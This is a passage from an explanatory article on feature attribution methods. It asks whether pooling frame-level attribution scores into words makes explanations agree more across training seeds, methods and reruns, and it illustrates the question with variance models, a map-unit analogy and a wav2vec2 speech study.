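# Does pooling fine-grained attribution scores into larger units make explanations agree more?

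## Attribution scores, pooling and the kinds of agreement

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They divide one input (a recording, a sentence, an image) into pieces and give each piece an attribution score for how much it contributed to the output. Engineers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor or a loan officer may use them to decide whether to trust a prediction. The scores are often unstable, so two training runs of the same network, or two techniques applied to the same prediction, may give the highest scores to different pieces. One possible remedy is to add up or average the scores over larger pieces, such as whole words instead of slivers of sound, in the hope that the noise cancels. Researchers have tried this on speech, text, images and time series, with mixed results.

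### From waveform to words

Suppose a model receives a two-second recording of the command "turn on the kitchen lights" and has to name the room. At 16,000 samples per second, the waveform is 32,000 numbers. Speech models such as wav2vec2 condense it into 20-millisecond frames of 320 samples each, so the command becomes about 100 frames. Those frames make up five words.

Any of these pieces can serve as the unit, the part of the input that receives one score. In speech, samples and frames are fine units and words are coarse ones. In text, the fine units are tokens (words or fragments of words) and the coarse ones are phrases or sentences. In images, pixels combine into regions. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* that, with fine units, a few seconds of audio yield tens of thousands of scores, too many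 to read one by one.

### How the methods produce a score

Here x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th unit, and f(x) is the model's output, in this example the model's confidence that the room is the kitchen. In *Captum*, a paper on an open-source library of attribution methods, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) divide most methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods differentiate the output with respect to the input, while perturbation-based methods alter the input and record how the output changes.

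The plain gradient, also called saliency, is the simplest:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when unit i changes slightly, and many users take its absolute value. It fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

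Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal (silence, or a black image). It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the model's confidence in "kitchen" is 0.95 for the command and 0.05 for silence, the frame scores sum to 0.90. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

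Feature ablation needs no gradient. It replaces one unit with its baseline value and takes the drop in output as the score:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with unit i replaced)

This takes one extra run of the model per unit. Its weakness is that it changes units one at a time. If the speaker says "kitchen" twice, silencing either occurrence alone may barely change the output, and both will then look unimportant.

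Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can switch off many units at once. The user chooses the units, such as words or superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels). LIME then switches off random subsets of them and runs the model on each altered input. For example, it might switch off "the" and "lights" in one draw and only "turn" in the next. It fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Each unit's score is its coefficient in that linear model. To keep the explanation readable, LIME retains only a small number of units.

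SHAP also works with subsets, but takes its rule for sharing credit from game theory. Add the units to an empty input in some order, record how much the output changes when unit i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of units, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out unit i, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a given way of representing absent units, this is the only additive scheme with three properties: the scores plus a base value equal the output, an absent unit gets zero, and a unit's score does not fall when its contribution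 grows.

Computing exact Shapley values requires considering every subset of an input's features, which is impractical when there are many features. Five words have 32 subsets, but 100 frames have about 10³⁰. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore samples on/off patterns and fits a linear regression, much as LIME does. It weights the patterns so that a regression over all of them would give the exact Shapley values.

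### Two routes to a score for a word

Pooling is the first route. A method scores the fine units, and the user then combines the scores inside each coarse unit into one pooled score by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The choice of operator can change the ranking, as in the invented scores below, where each operator ranks a different word first.

| Word | Frame scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
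| on | 3, 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| kitchen | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| lights | 6, −5, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

The sum favours long words because they contain more frames. But it preserves completeness, so if every frame belongs to some word, the word scores from Integrated Gradients still add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues used this property on a chemistry model to show that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%.

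Taking the mean removes the advantage that longer units have in a sum. Shen and colleagues sum the scores of waveform samples within each frame but average the frame scores within each word, because words differ in length. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a similar approach in XRAI, an image method that sums the Integrated Gradients scores in a region and divides by the region's area. The maximum depends on only one frame, so it cannot average anything out.

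The pooled score also depends on how signs are handled. In "lights", a 6 and a −5 nearly cancel in the sum and the mean. Taking absolute values first gives a sum of 12 and a tie with "kitchen".

The second route skips the fine scores. The method removes or alters a whole word at once and uses the change in the output as the word's score. In the Captum library, the user supplies a mask that assigns samples to groups. According to Captum's *Feature Ablation* documentation, the program ablates each group together and gives every member the same score, the change in output for the group. LIME and SHAP also accept words as units. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients score every input value separately, so any grouping has to happen afterwards. For the kitchen command, whole-word ablation takes five altered runs of the model, compared with about 100 for frames and 32,000 for samples.

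Pooling the finer-grained scores within a word may not give the same score as removing the whole word. A study that finds stable word-level explanations by removing whole words therefore does not show that pooling works.

### Three kinds of agreement

Seed agreement is how similar a method's explanations of the same input are across models that differ only in their random training seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. It is meant to show whether an explanation depends on those chance elements. Shen and colleagues treat low seed agreement as evidence against the attribution method because they assume that models which start from one pre-trained network and reach near-perfect accuracy rely on comparable cues. That assumption is reasonable, but it can fail when an input contains several cues that are each sufficient for the prediction. Two equally accurate models may then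 use different cues, and an ideal method would give the two models different scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive identical attributions, and Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. But retrained networks rarely compute the same function. They may give the same answer to every test recording and still differ on faded or partly silenced versions of those recordings, which are the inputs that Integrated Gradients, ablation, LIME and SHAP feed to the model.

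Method agreement is how similar the explanations are when different methods explain the same prediction of the same model. Since the model is fixed, any difference comes from the methods and their settings, and it doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each factor ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first factor 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Ablation to zero would give each factor 1, since removing either one makes the product zero. Each result correctly answers a slightly different question. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreement to systematic differences in how methods divide the credit for interactions between features and how they treat features that depend on one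 another.

Rerun agreement is how similar the explanations are when a method that uses random sampling is run again on the same model and input. Only the random draws differ, so it isolates sampling error. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and ablation don't sample randomly, so their rerun agreement is perfect apart from small numerical effects. Sampling error is a real concern for LIME and sampled Shapley values. Captum's Shapley sampler, for example, adds the units in a new random order on each pass and averages over the passes. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of sampled orders, so four times the computation halves the typical error. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weighting, whereas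 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Measuring agreement

Comparing raw scores is rarely useful. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into explanations that disagreed. All but one of the 25 held that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a probability. Most of them looked at which features ranked highest, and in what order. The usual measures of agreement also compare top features and their order.

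Top-share overlap is the fraction of the highest-scoring units that two explanations have in common. Shen and colleagues use the top 20%. With 100 frames, that is 20 frames from each explanation, and if 12 appear in both, the overlap is 12/20 = 0.60. Krishna and colleagues define the same quantity for a fixed number k of features. They pick the features by magnitude, so a strongly negative score also counts as high.

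Jaccard overlap divides the number of units common to both sets by the number that appear in either set. For the same frames, that is 12/(20 + 20 − 12) = 12/28, or 0.43. This is lower than the plain overlap only because the denominator is larger, so an overlap from one study can't be compared directly with a Jaccard value from another.

Rank correlation uses the order of all the units, or of some chosen set of them. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose one explanation ranks five words in the order "kitchen", "lights", "on", "turn", "the", and a second swaps the first two. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the squared differences in rank, is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.90. Kendall's coefficient compares the order of each pair of words. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one reverses, so it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. But the top 20% of five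 words is a single word, which differs between the two explanations, so their top-share overlap is 0. Two sensible measures can therefore give nearly opposite results for the same pair of explanations. The gap is widest when there are few units, and pooling reduces their number.

Even randomly shuffled scores overlap to some extent by chance, and this chance level depends on how many units there are and how many one selects.

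### Reliability is not faithfulness

All three kinds of agreement concern reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same answer when repeated under similar conditions. Shen and colleagues borrow the term from psychometrics and contrast it with validity, which for attribution largely means faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model relies on. A method that always gave its highest score to the first word of a command would be perfectly reliable but would provide no information about the model.

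Real methods can come close to this. Sarpong and Commey recount a finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for images, produced much the same maps after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random values. A method like that could score well on seed agreement because its maps depend little on what the network learned. Pooling can also make agreement trivial. If the entire recording is treated as one unit, every explanation ranks it first. So a rise in agreement after pooling is useful only if the pooled scores still distinguish the parts of the input that drive the model from the parts that do not.

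### The expectation under test

A small example shows why pooling might increase agreement. Suppose one training run gives the three frames of a short word the scores 3, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 3 and 2. The runs disagree about which frame matters most, but both sets of scores sum to 6, so they agree exactly about the word. If each frame score is a stable part plus a random error, and the errors fall on either side of zero, then adding frames should keep the stable part and cancel much of the error. Shen and colleagues state the same intuition, that aggregation should smooth out small variations and increase agreement, but their speech results went against it.

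## When averaging should raise agreement, and when it should not

In the three-frame example, the errors fall on either side of the word's stable score and cancel. Errors cancel reliably only if they are independent from one frame to the next. If one training run scores every frame of "kitchen" two points too high, the word's average is also two points too high. Averaging can also remove detail on which the two runs agreed. A simple variance model shows how these effects trade off. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so it can't predict how a real network will behave until someone measures the model's four quantities.

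### Four parts of a score

Take two sets of explanations for the same inputs and call them runs. They might come from two training seeds, or from two repetitions of a sampling method. Each coarse unit, here a word, contains m fine units, here frames. The score of one frame in one run is the sum of four independent parts, each with a mean of zero:

score = a + b + c + d

| Part | Variance | Same in both runs? | Same for all frames of the word? | Example |
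|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | Yes | Yes | Both runs rely on "kitchen", so all its frames score high |
| b | B | Yes | No | Both runs react mostly to the "k" at the start |
| c | C | No | Yes | One run relies on "kitchen" more than the other does |
| d | D | No | No | Frame-by-frame jitter |

The correlation between the runs is the variance they share divided by the total variance of one run. Only a and b are shared, so for single frames

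r(fine) = (A + B) / (A + B + C + D)

Now average the scores over the m frames of each word. Parts a and c take the same value in every frame, so averaging leaves them alone. Parts b and d vary independently from frame to frame, and the mean of m independent values has 1/m of their variance. The correlation between the pooled scores is therefore

r(pooled) = (A + B/m) / (A + B/m + C + D/m)

If every word has the same number of frames, m, summing gives the same correlation as averaging, because it only multiplies each averaged score by m. The formula doesn't cover pooling by the maximum.

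Pooling raises the correlation when it raises the ratio of shared to run-specific variance:

(A + B/m) / (C + D/m) > (A + B) / (C + D)

After cross-multiplying, AC and BD/m appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is (1 − 1/m)AD > (1 − 1/m)BC, so for any m above 1 the condition is

AD > BC

This condition is equivalent to A/(A + B) > C/(C + D), where the left side is the fraction of the shared signal that is uniform across a word and the right side is the same fraction for the run-specific deviation. Pooling raises agreement when the shared signal is more uniform across a word than the run-specific deviation is.

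For given values of A, B, C and D, the number of frames, m, affects how far the correlation moves but not the direction. But moving from words to sentences also changes these four values. A signal that is uniform within each word varies within the sentence, which shifts variance from A to B.

### Three cases that start at 0.20

The kitchen command has about 100 frames and five words, or 20 frames per word on average. The cases below all have a correlation of 0.20 between single frames.

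| Case | One frame | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 100 | Limit for large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, D = 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1 |
| A = 1, C = 1, D = 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A = 0.2, B = 0.8, C = 1, D = 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With A = 1 and D = 4, every frame carries the same signal plus its own independent error. This is the situation that people usually have in mind when they expect pooling to help. Test theory has a formula for it, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. They wanted to know how much more reliable an exam becomes when the examiner adds questions of the same kind. If r is the reliability of one question, the reliability of m questions is

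r(m) = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For r = 0.20 and m = 20 this is 4/4.8, or 0.83, the same value as the variance model gives when B and C are zero. The gains diminish quickly, so reaching a correlation of 0.95 would take 76 frames. The formula also assumes that the added questions are comparable to the existing ones, with independent errors.

Moving one unit of variance from D to C lowers the pooled correlation from 0.83 to 0.47. Averaging does not reduce part c, so the correlation cannot rise above A/(A + C), which is 0.50 here, however many frames a word has. Run-specific deviations in two frames of the same word now have a correlation of C/(C + D) = 0.25, so averaging 20 such frames reduces the error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent frames would (20/(1 + 19 × 0.25) ≈ 3.5).

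With A = 0.2 and B = 0.8, the runs agree mostly about which part of a word matters and only slightly about which word matters. Pooling discards most of that agreement. The shared variance falls from 1 to 0.24, while the run-specific variance falls from 4 to 1.15, a smaller drop in proportion. Because AD (0.6) is less than BC (0.8), the correlation goes down. This doesn't mean the arithmetic or the explanations are wrong, since a word-level score can't express agreement about the parts of a word.

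Studies often report the overlap of the top 20% of units instead of a correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the list is long, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.28, compared with 0.20 by chance. The pooled correlations of 0.83, 0.47 and 0.17 correspond to overlaps of about 0.68, 0.42 and 0.27. Pooling therefore changes the overlap in the same direction as the correlation, but by less.

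### Where shared deviations come from

Redundant cues are one likely source of part c. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study models trained on correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. They prove that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). This is because some equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between them. Their theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, and many of their numerical bounds are for tree-based models, so it applies to the frames of a single recording only by analogy.

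The analogy is still useful because the effect of pooling depends on where the redundant cues lie. If they are all frames of one word, retraining may move credit from one frame to another without changing the word's total. Pooling then removes the disagreement completely, which is better than averaging independent errors. But if the speaker says "kitchen" and then "cooker", and either word is enough to identify the room, one run may rely on the first word and another on the second. The scores of all the frames in a word then rise or fall together, which is part c, and averaging within the word doesn't help.

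Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many retrained models instead, and recommend at least 25. In the variance model, this divides both C and D by the number of models. Two separate groups of 25 models would have a pooled correlation of 1/(1 + 1.15/25) = 0.96 in the second case, compared with 0.47 for two single models. However, each group requires 25 training runs, and the result describes the group's average behaviour rather than the one model an engineer may need to debug.

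A run-specific deviation is not always an error, either. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes the noise added by an explainer's random sampling from real differences in how trained models behave, and warns that the two are hard to tell apart. In rerun agreement, c and d are only sampling error, but in seed agreement they may also reflect real differences between the models.

The model fits agreement between methods less well. When two methods deviate from the shared signal by different amounts, the total variance in the denominator becomes the geometric mean of the two methods' variances, so the condition no longer reduces to AD > BC. Also, if two methods treat interactions between words differently, the difference will affect the whole word every time, so much of their disagreement is likely to remain after pooling.

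Anyone who has the fine scores from two runs can estimate the four variances. The covariance between the runs is A + B for single frames and A + B/m after pooling. In the third case, the two covariances would be 1.00 and 0.24. Their difference, 0.76, equals B × 19/20, so B = 0.8 and A = 0.2. Subtracting the covariance from the total variance at each level leaves two values that give C and D in the same way.

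Such estimates need plenty of data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does a related decomposition for benchmarks of sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside language models. It separates real differences between versions of the tool from training-seed noise, using four versions with three seeds each. With so few runs, random noise alone pushes the share of variation attributed to real differences above zero, so the paper counts only a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence.

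### When positive and negative scores cancel

Many attribution methods give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the prediction. Pooling signed scores can destroy almost perfect agreement, as in this invented example with two frames per word.

| Word | Run 1 frames | Run 2 frames | Run 1 sum | Run 2 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 9, −8 | 8, −9 | 1 | −1 |
| lights | 7, −7 | 7, −7 | 0 | 0 |

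The four frame scores from run 1 and run 2 have a correlation above 0.99. But the large positive and negative scores mostly cancel when summed, so the small remainder determines the word ranking. As a result, run 1 ranks "kitchen" first and run 2 ranks "lights" first. In the variance model, B is large and A is close to zero.

Taking absolute values before pooling solves the problem here, since both runs then give "kitchen" 17 and "lights" 14. But the pooled scores then measure how much activity a word contains, not whether the word supports the prediction. Taking absolute values also has a statistical drawback, because errors no longer cancel once they are all positive. Suppose the frame errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A word whose true score is 0 in every frame gets an average absolute score of about 0.80, and a word whose true score is always 0.5 gets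 about 0.90. Taking absolute values therefore shrinks the expected gap between the words from 0.5 to about 0.1.

Alternatively, one can average the signed scores first and then take the absolute value. Averaging then reduces the errors before they lose their sign, but a word with strong positive and negative parts still ends up near zero. Neither order suits every purpose. Shen and colleagues pool the signed scores without taking absolute values, so positive and negative scores may cancel in their word-level results.

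### Agreement from length alone

So far every word has had the same number of frames. When lengths differ, summed scores can agree even if the two runs have nothing in common except the word boundaries.

Suppose every frame score in both runs is an independent random number with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A word with L frames has an expected sum of L in both runs, so longer words get higher sums in both. If μ is the mean frame score and σ² its variance, the correlation between the sums is

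r = μ² × Var(L) / (μ² × Var(L) + σ² × mean(L))

If lengths are spread evenly between 5 and 35 frames, the mean length is 20 and the variance is 30²/12 = 75. The correlation is then 75/(75 + 20) = 0.79 (or 0.80 if lengths can only be whole numbers), while the correlation between single frames is exactly 0. The difference comes entirely from variation in word length, but someone who computed both figures might conclude that pooling had revealed strong agreement hidden by noise.

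Averaging within each word brings the correlation back to 0, because the expected mean is 1 whatever the word's length. But a mean over 5 frames still varies more than a mean over 35, so short words are more likely to rank at the very top or bottom. For normally distributed scores with these lengths, the top 20% of words from two unrelated runs would overlap by about 0.22 instead of 0.20, a difference small enough to ignore in most comparisons.

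The artefact in sums depends on the mean frame score. With a mean of 0.2 and the same variance, the correlation would be only 0.13, and with a mean of zero it would be zero. Taking absolute values makes the artefact worse because they are never negative. Even if the frame scores are pure noise around zero, summing their absolute values over the same words gives a correlation of 0.87 between unrelated runs.

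A long word may well contribute more in total than a short one, and a user who wants totals has good reason to sum the scores. But if two explanations agree only because of word length, they give the user no information beyond the number of frames in each word.

A shuffled baseline can expose the problem if the shuffling comes before the summing. If the frame scores are shuffled within each recording and then summed over the words, the sums still depend on length. The baseline in this example is then also about 0.79, so the observed agreement is no higher than length alone would produce. Shuffling the word sums themselves breaks the link with length and gives a baseline near 0, which makes the same agreement look misleadingly strong.

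### Few units make overlap erratic

Pooling turns a list of 100 frames into a list of five or eight words. This changes the agreement expected by chance, even when the scores contain no information.

A small part of any rise in Jaccard overlap from frames to words may come from the shorter list. The top quarter of eight words is two words, and there are 28 possible pairs. For two unrelated explanations, one of these pairs matches the first explanation's top two exactly (an overlap of 1), 12 share one word with it (1/3) and 15 share none (0). The expected overlap is therefore (1 + 12 × 1/3)/28 = 5/28, or 0.18, compared with 0.14 for the top quarter of a very long list.

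The spread changes more than the average. When each explanation selects two words out of eight, the Jaccard overlap between unrelated explanations has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for 25 frames out of 100. More than four in ten unrelated pairs of word-level explanations reach an overlap of 1/3, and one in 28 reaches 1. Averaging over hundreds of inputs reduces this variation, but a reader looking at the explanation of a single recording has nothing to average. The problem also appears with longer texts. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares explanation methods by their top 20 tokens, partly because the Jaccard values varied more from pair to pair with only the top 5 or 10.

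Plain top-share overlap has a simpler chance level, k/n for the top k of n units. Pooling doesn't change it if the selected fraction stays the same, but with few units, rounding k to a whole number can change that fraction. The top 20% of 100 frames is 20 frames, which gives a chance level of 0.20. The top 20% of eight words is 1.6 words, so k has to be either 1, with a chance level of 0.125, or 2, with a chance level of 0.25.

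Dividing the overlap by its chance level is one way to compare lists of different lengths. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a paper on automated descriptions of features inside neural networks, calls this ratio lift. It takes the Jaccard overlap expected by chance to be k/(2N − k), where k is the length of each list and N is the number of features. This is a good approximation for long lists but too low for short ones. For two units out of eight, it gives 2/14 = 0.14, whereas the exact value is 0.18. Random rankings would then have an average lift of 1.25 instead of 1.

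Another way is to subtract the chance level and rescale, so that chance agreement becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

corrected overlap = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) describes correcting for chance agreement as an established solution, used in the adjusted Rand index for comparing clusterings, but not standard in medical imaging. With the correction, a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 becomes 0.19 for two words out of eight and 0.22 for the top quarter of a long list. This removes the difference in average chance overlap between short and long lists, but the score for a single short explanation is still as erratic as before.

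### The same problem on maps

Geographers and sociologists ran into a similar problem much earlier. They often have figures for counties or states instead of individual people, and correlations between such figures depend on which areas they use. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across areas. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger census divisions. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changed sign, from 0.118 across individuals to −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions. Immigrants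 were more often illiterate than other residents, but areas with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy.

Robinson showed that a correlation between areas, which he called an ecological correlation, depends on the overall correlation between individuals, the average correlation within areas, and how strongly each variable clusters by area. If both variables cluster equally, the correlation between areas is larger than the overall individual correlation exactly when the average correlation within areas is smaller than it.

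The two runs in the variance model cluster to the same degree, so his condition applies. The correlation between runs within a word is B/(B + D), which is below the overall frame correlation when AD > BC, as before. To check this before pooling, one can subtract each word's mean from its frame scores, compute the correlation between the runs, and compare it with the correlation for the original scores. In the third numerical case, the within-word correlation is 0.8/3.8 = 0.21, just above the overall 0.20, so pooling lowers agreement.

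Robinson expected correlations among people to grow as areas were merged, because people in the same area are relatively alike and so, he thought, the within-area correlation was never the larger one. That expectation does not carry over to attribution scores, since two runs might agree well about which frames stand out inside a word but poorly about which word matters.

Later work is more cautious about the direction of the effect, even for maps. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) distinguish a scale problem (how large the units are) from a zoning problem (where their borders lie). They simulated data on a 100-by-100 grid, merged the grid into blocks of 4 to 100 cells, and then shifted the blocks by one cell. In some versions, an association that was significantly negative for single cells became significantly positive for most block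 layouts. They argue that such changes are unpredictable.

They also show that the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote varies with the choice of unit. For congressional districts, it runs from almost −1 in Idaho to almost +1 in Minnesota. Idaho is the most extreme case of the erratic behaviour of short lists, because it has only two districts, and a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1 unless one of the variables doesn't vary.

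Borders matter even when the number and size of units stay the same. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) gives the proportion of non-white residents in Washington, D.C., as 0.69 for the whole city, 0.72 by census tract and 0.56 by zip code. Tracts and zip codes differ somewhat in number as well as in borders, but the variance model isolates the effect of borders. In the first numerical case, suppose the words are replaced with 20-frame windows that each cover half of one word and half of the next. If the two words have independent signals, the shared variance after pooling is 0.5 instead of 1, while the error variance is still 0.2. The correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, although every window contains as many frames as a word.

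Lee and colleagues argue that the best response is to choose a unit for theoretical reasons and justify the choice. When no single unit is clearly right, they recommend checking whether the result holds across several layouts. For a spoken command, words are easy to justify because the task depends on which words the speaker uses. They are harder to justify when the model has to recognise the speaker's voice, since the useful cues may run through the whole recording. A user could then try windows of several sizes and starting points. Changing the layout only regroups the same frame scores, whereas removing each window from the recording would produce new scores.

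## Speech: pooling frames into words

Shen and colleagues presented a direct test of pooling at the speech conference Interspeech in August 2025. They trained the same model nine times, scored the same recordings with each copy, and measured seed agreement for raw scores, frames and words. Pooling made little difference. Agreement was much higher when they silenced whole words instead of pooling scores, but only on tasks that depend on particular words.

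### Nine copies of one model

The model was wav2vec2-base, a network pre-trained on unlabelled speech. Its first part is a convolutional network (CNN) that turns the waveform into one vector of several hundred numbers per 20-millisecond frame. Shen and colleagues call these vectors the CNN embedding. A transformer then processes all the frames together. To make a classifier, the team added a small output layer, called a classification head, and continued training on labelled recordings, a step known as fine-tuning. They repeated this step with nine random seeds for each task.

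Two of the tasks were identifying the speaker's gender and identifying the speaker. For these, Shen and colleagues took 12,040 Common Voice recordings, 301 from each of 40 speakers, and kept 20% for testing. The third task was intent classification on Fluent Speech Commands, a set of spoken commands to a home assistant. For each command, the model predicts an action, an object and a location, with a separate head for each. The researchers expected intent to depend mostly on specific words, and gender and speaker identity mostly on the sound of the voice. If pooling into words helps because words are the natural unit, it should help most on intent.

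The CNN stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so all nine copies compute the same embedding for a given recording, and any difference between them comes from the transformer or the head. All nine also start from the same pre-trained weights. Networks trained from scratch would probably differ more, so this is a fairly easy test of seed agreement.

The comparison makes sense only if the copies behave alike, and on the test recordings they did:

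| Measure | Gender | Speaker | Action | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kappa, all recordings | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kappa, recordings with an error | 0.356 | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.591 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how often the nine copies give the same answer, rescaled so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The last row makes agreement look worse than it is. It includes every recording that at least one copy got wrong, which selects for disagreement. Its gender figure also covers a few dozen recordings at most, because the gender test set has about 2,400 recordings and an accuracy of 0.999 means two or three errors per copy.

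*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses a stricter design than Shen and colleagues, who average over their whole dataset. It starts with 200 fine-tuned copies, keeps those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and explains only texts that all of them label the same way. Including recordings that the copies label differently can't account for Shen and colleagues' low agreement, though. Two copies that are each 99% accurate give different answers on at most 2% of recordings, so dropping those recordings would change the average overlap by about 0.02 at most.

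### From samples to words

Shen and colleagues used saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation from the Captum library. They applied each method to three forms of the input: the waveform, the CNN embedding and the spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency in each frame. Since wav2vec2 accepts only waveforms, they placed an inverse Fourier transform in front of it to convert spectrograms back into waveforms. They used silence as the baseline for every method that needs one.

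They then scored units at four levels:

| Level | Unit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | One waveform sample, or one number in a spectrogram or embedding frame | The raw score |
| Frame | 20 milliseconds | Sum of the raw scores in the frame |
| Word, pooled | One spoken word | Mean of the scores within the word |
| Word, removed | One spoken word | Effect of altering the whole word at once (LIME and ablation only) |

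The word boundaries come from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to the audio and returns a start and end time for each word. When pooling, Shen and colleagues discarded every stretch without a word, such as a pause.

Shen and colleagues kept the signs of the scores when pooling, but not every speech study does. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a paper on recognising speech from sound and video together, sums absolute Shapley values over stretches of the input, then calculates the share of each stretch's total that goes to early, middle or late words of the transcript. Absolute values suit that purpose because the aim is to find where influence goes, whatever its sign. In Shen and colleagues' study, positive and negative scores may have cancelled out when pooled, damaging the rankings.

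LIME and ablation used coarser units than the gradient methods. Altering tens of thousands of waveform samples one at a time would take too long, so Shen and colleagues grouped the samples into 10-millisecond spans. A 20-millisecond frame then combines only two measurements, compared with 320 for a gradient method. Pooling LIME or ablation scores from the waveform into frames therefore has little noise to cancel.

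To measure agreement, they took the highest-scoring 20% of units in each recording. For copies i and j, the inter-seed agreement (ISA) is

ISA(i, j) = (1/N) × Σₙ |Tᵢₙ ∩ Tⱼₙ| / |Tᵢₙ|

where N is the number of recordings and Tᵢₙ is the set of top-scoring units in recording n according to copy i. This is top-share overlap averaged over recordings. If two copies share 12 of their top 20 frames in one recording and 8 of 20 in another, their ISA over the two is 0.50.

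Nine copies form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs, and the paper shows the 36 agreement values for each condition as a boxplot. These values are not independent, because each copy belongs to eight pairs, so one unusual training run affects 22% of them. For comparison, Shen and colleagues shuffled the scores within each recording, recomputed the agreement and drew the median as a dashed line.

### Pooling left the pattern unchanged

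Without pooling, agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. LIME was barely above the shuffled baseline in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the form of the input.

The exception was Integrated Gradients on the CNN embedding for gender, with a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread between pairs. Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling, and averaging over some 2,400 recordings limits the effect of chance in individual recordings. If Shen and colleagues used the whole test set, most of the spread must come from the models, with some pairs of copies relying on more similar evidence than others. Low seed agreement would then partly reflect differences between the models, which no pooling method should be expected to remove.

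Pooling into frames and words did not change these patterns. Integrated Gradients generally stayed ahead, and no method exceeded 0.6 at word level on the intent tasks. Shen and colleagues call this surprising.

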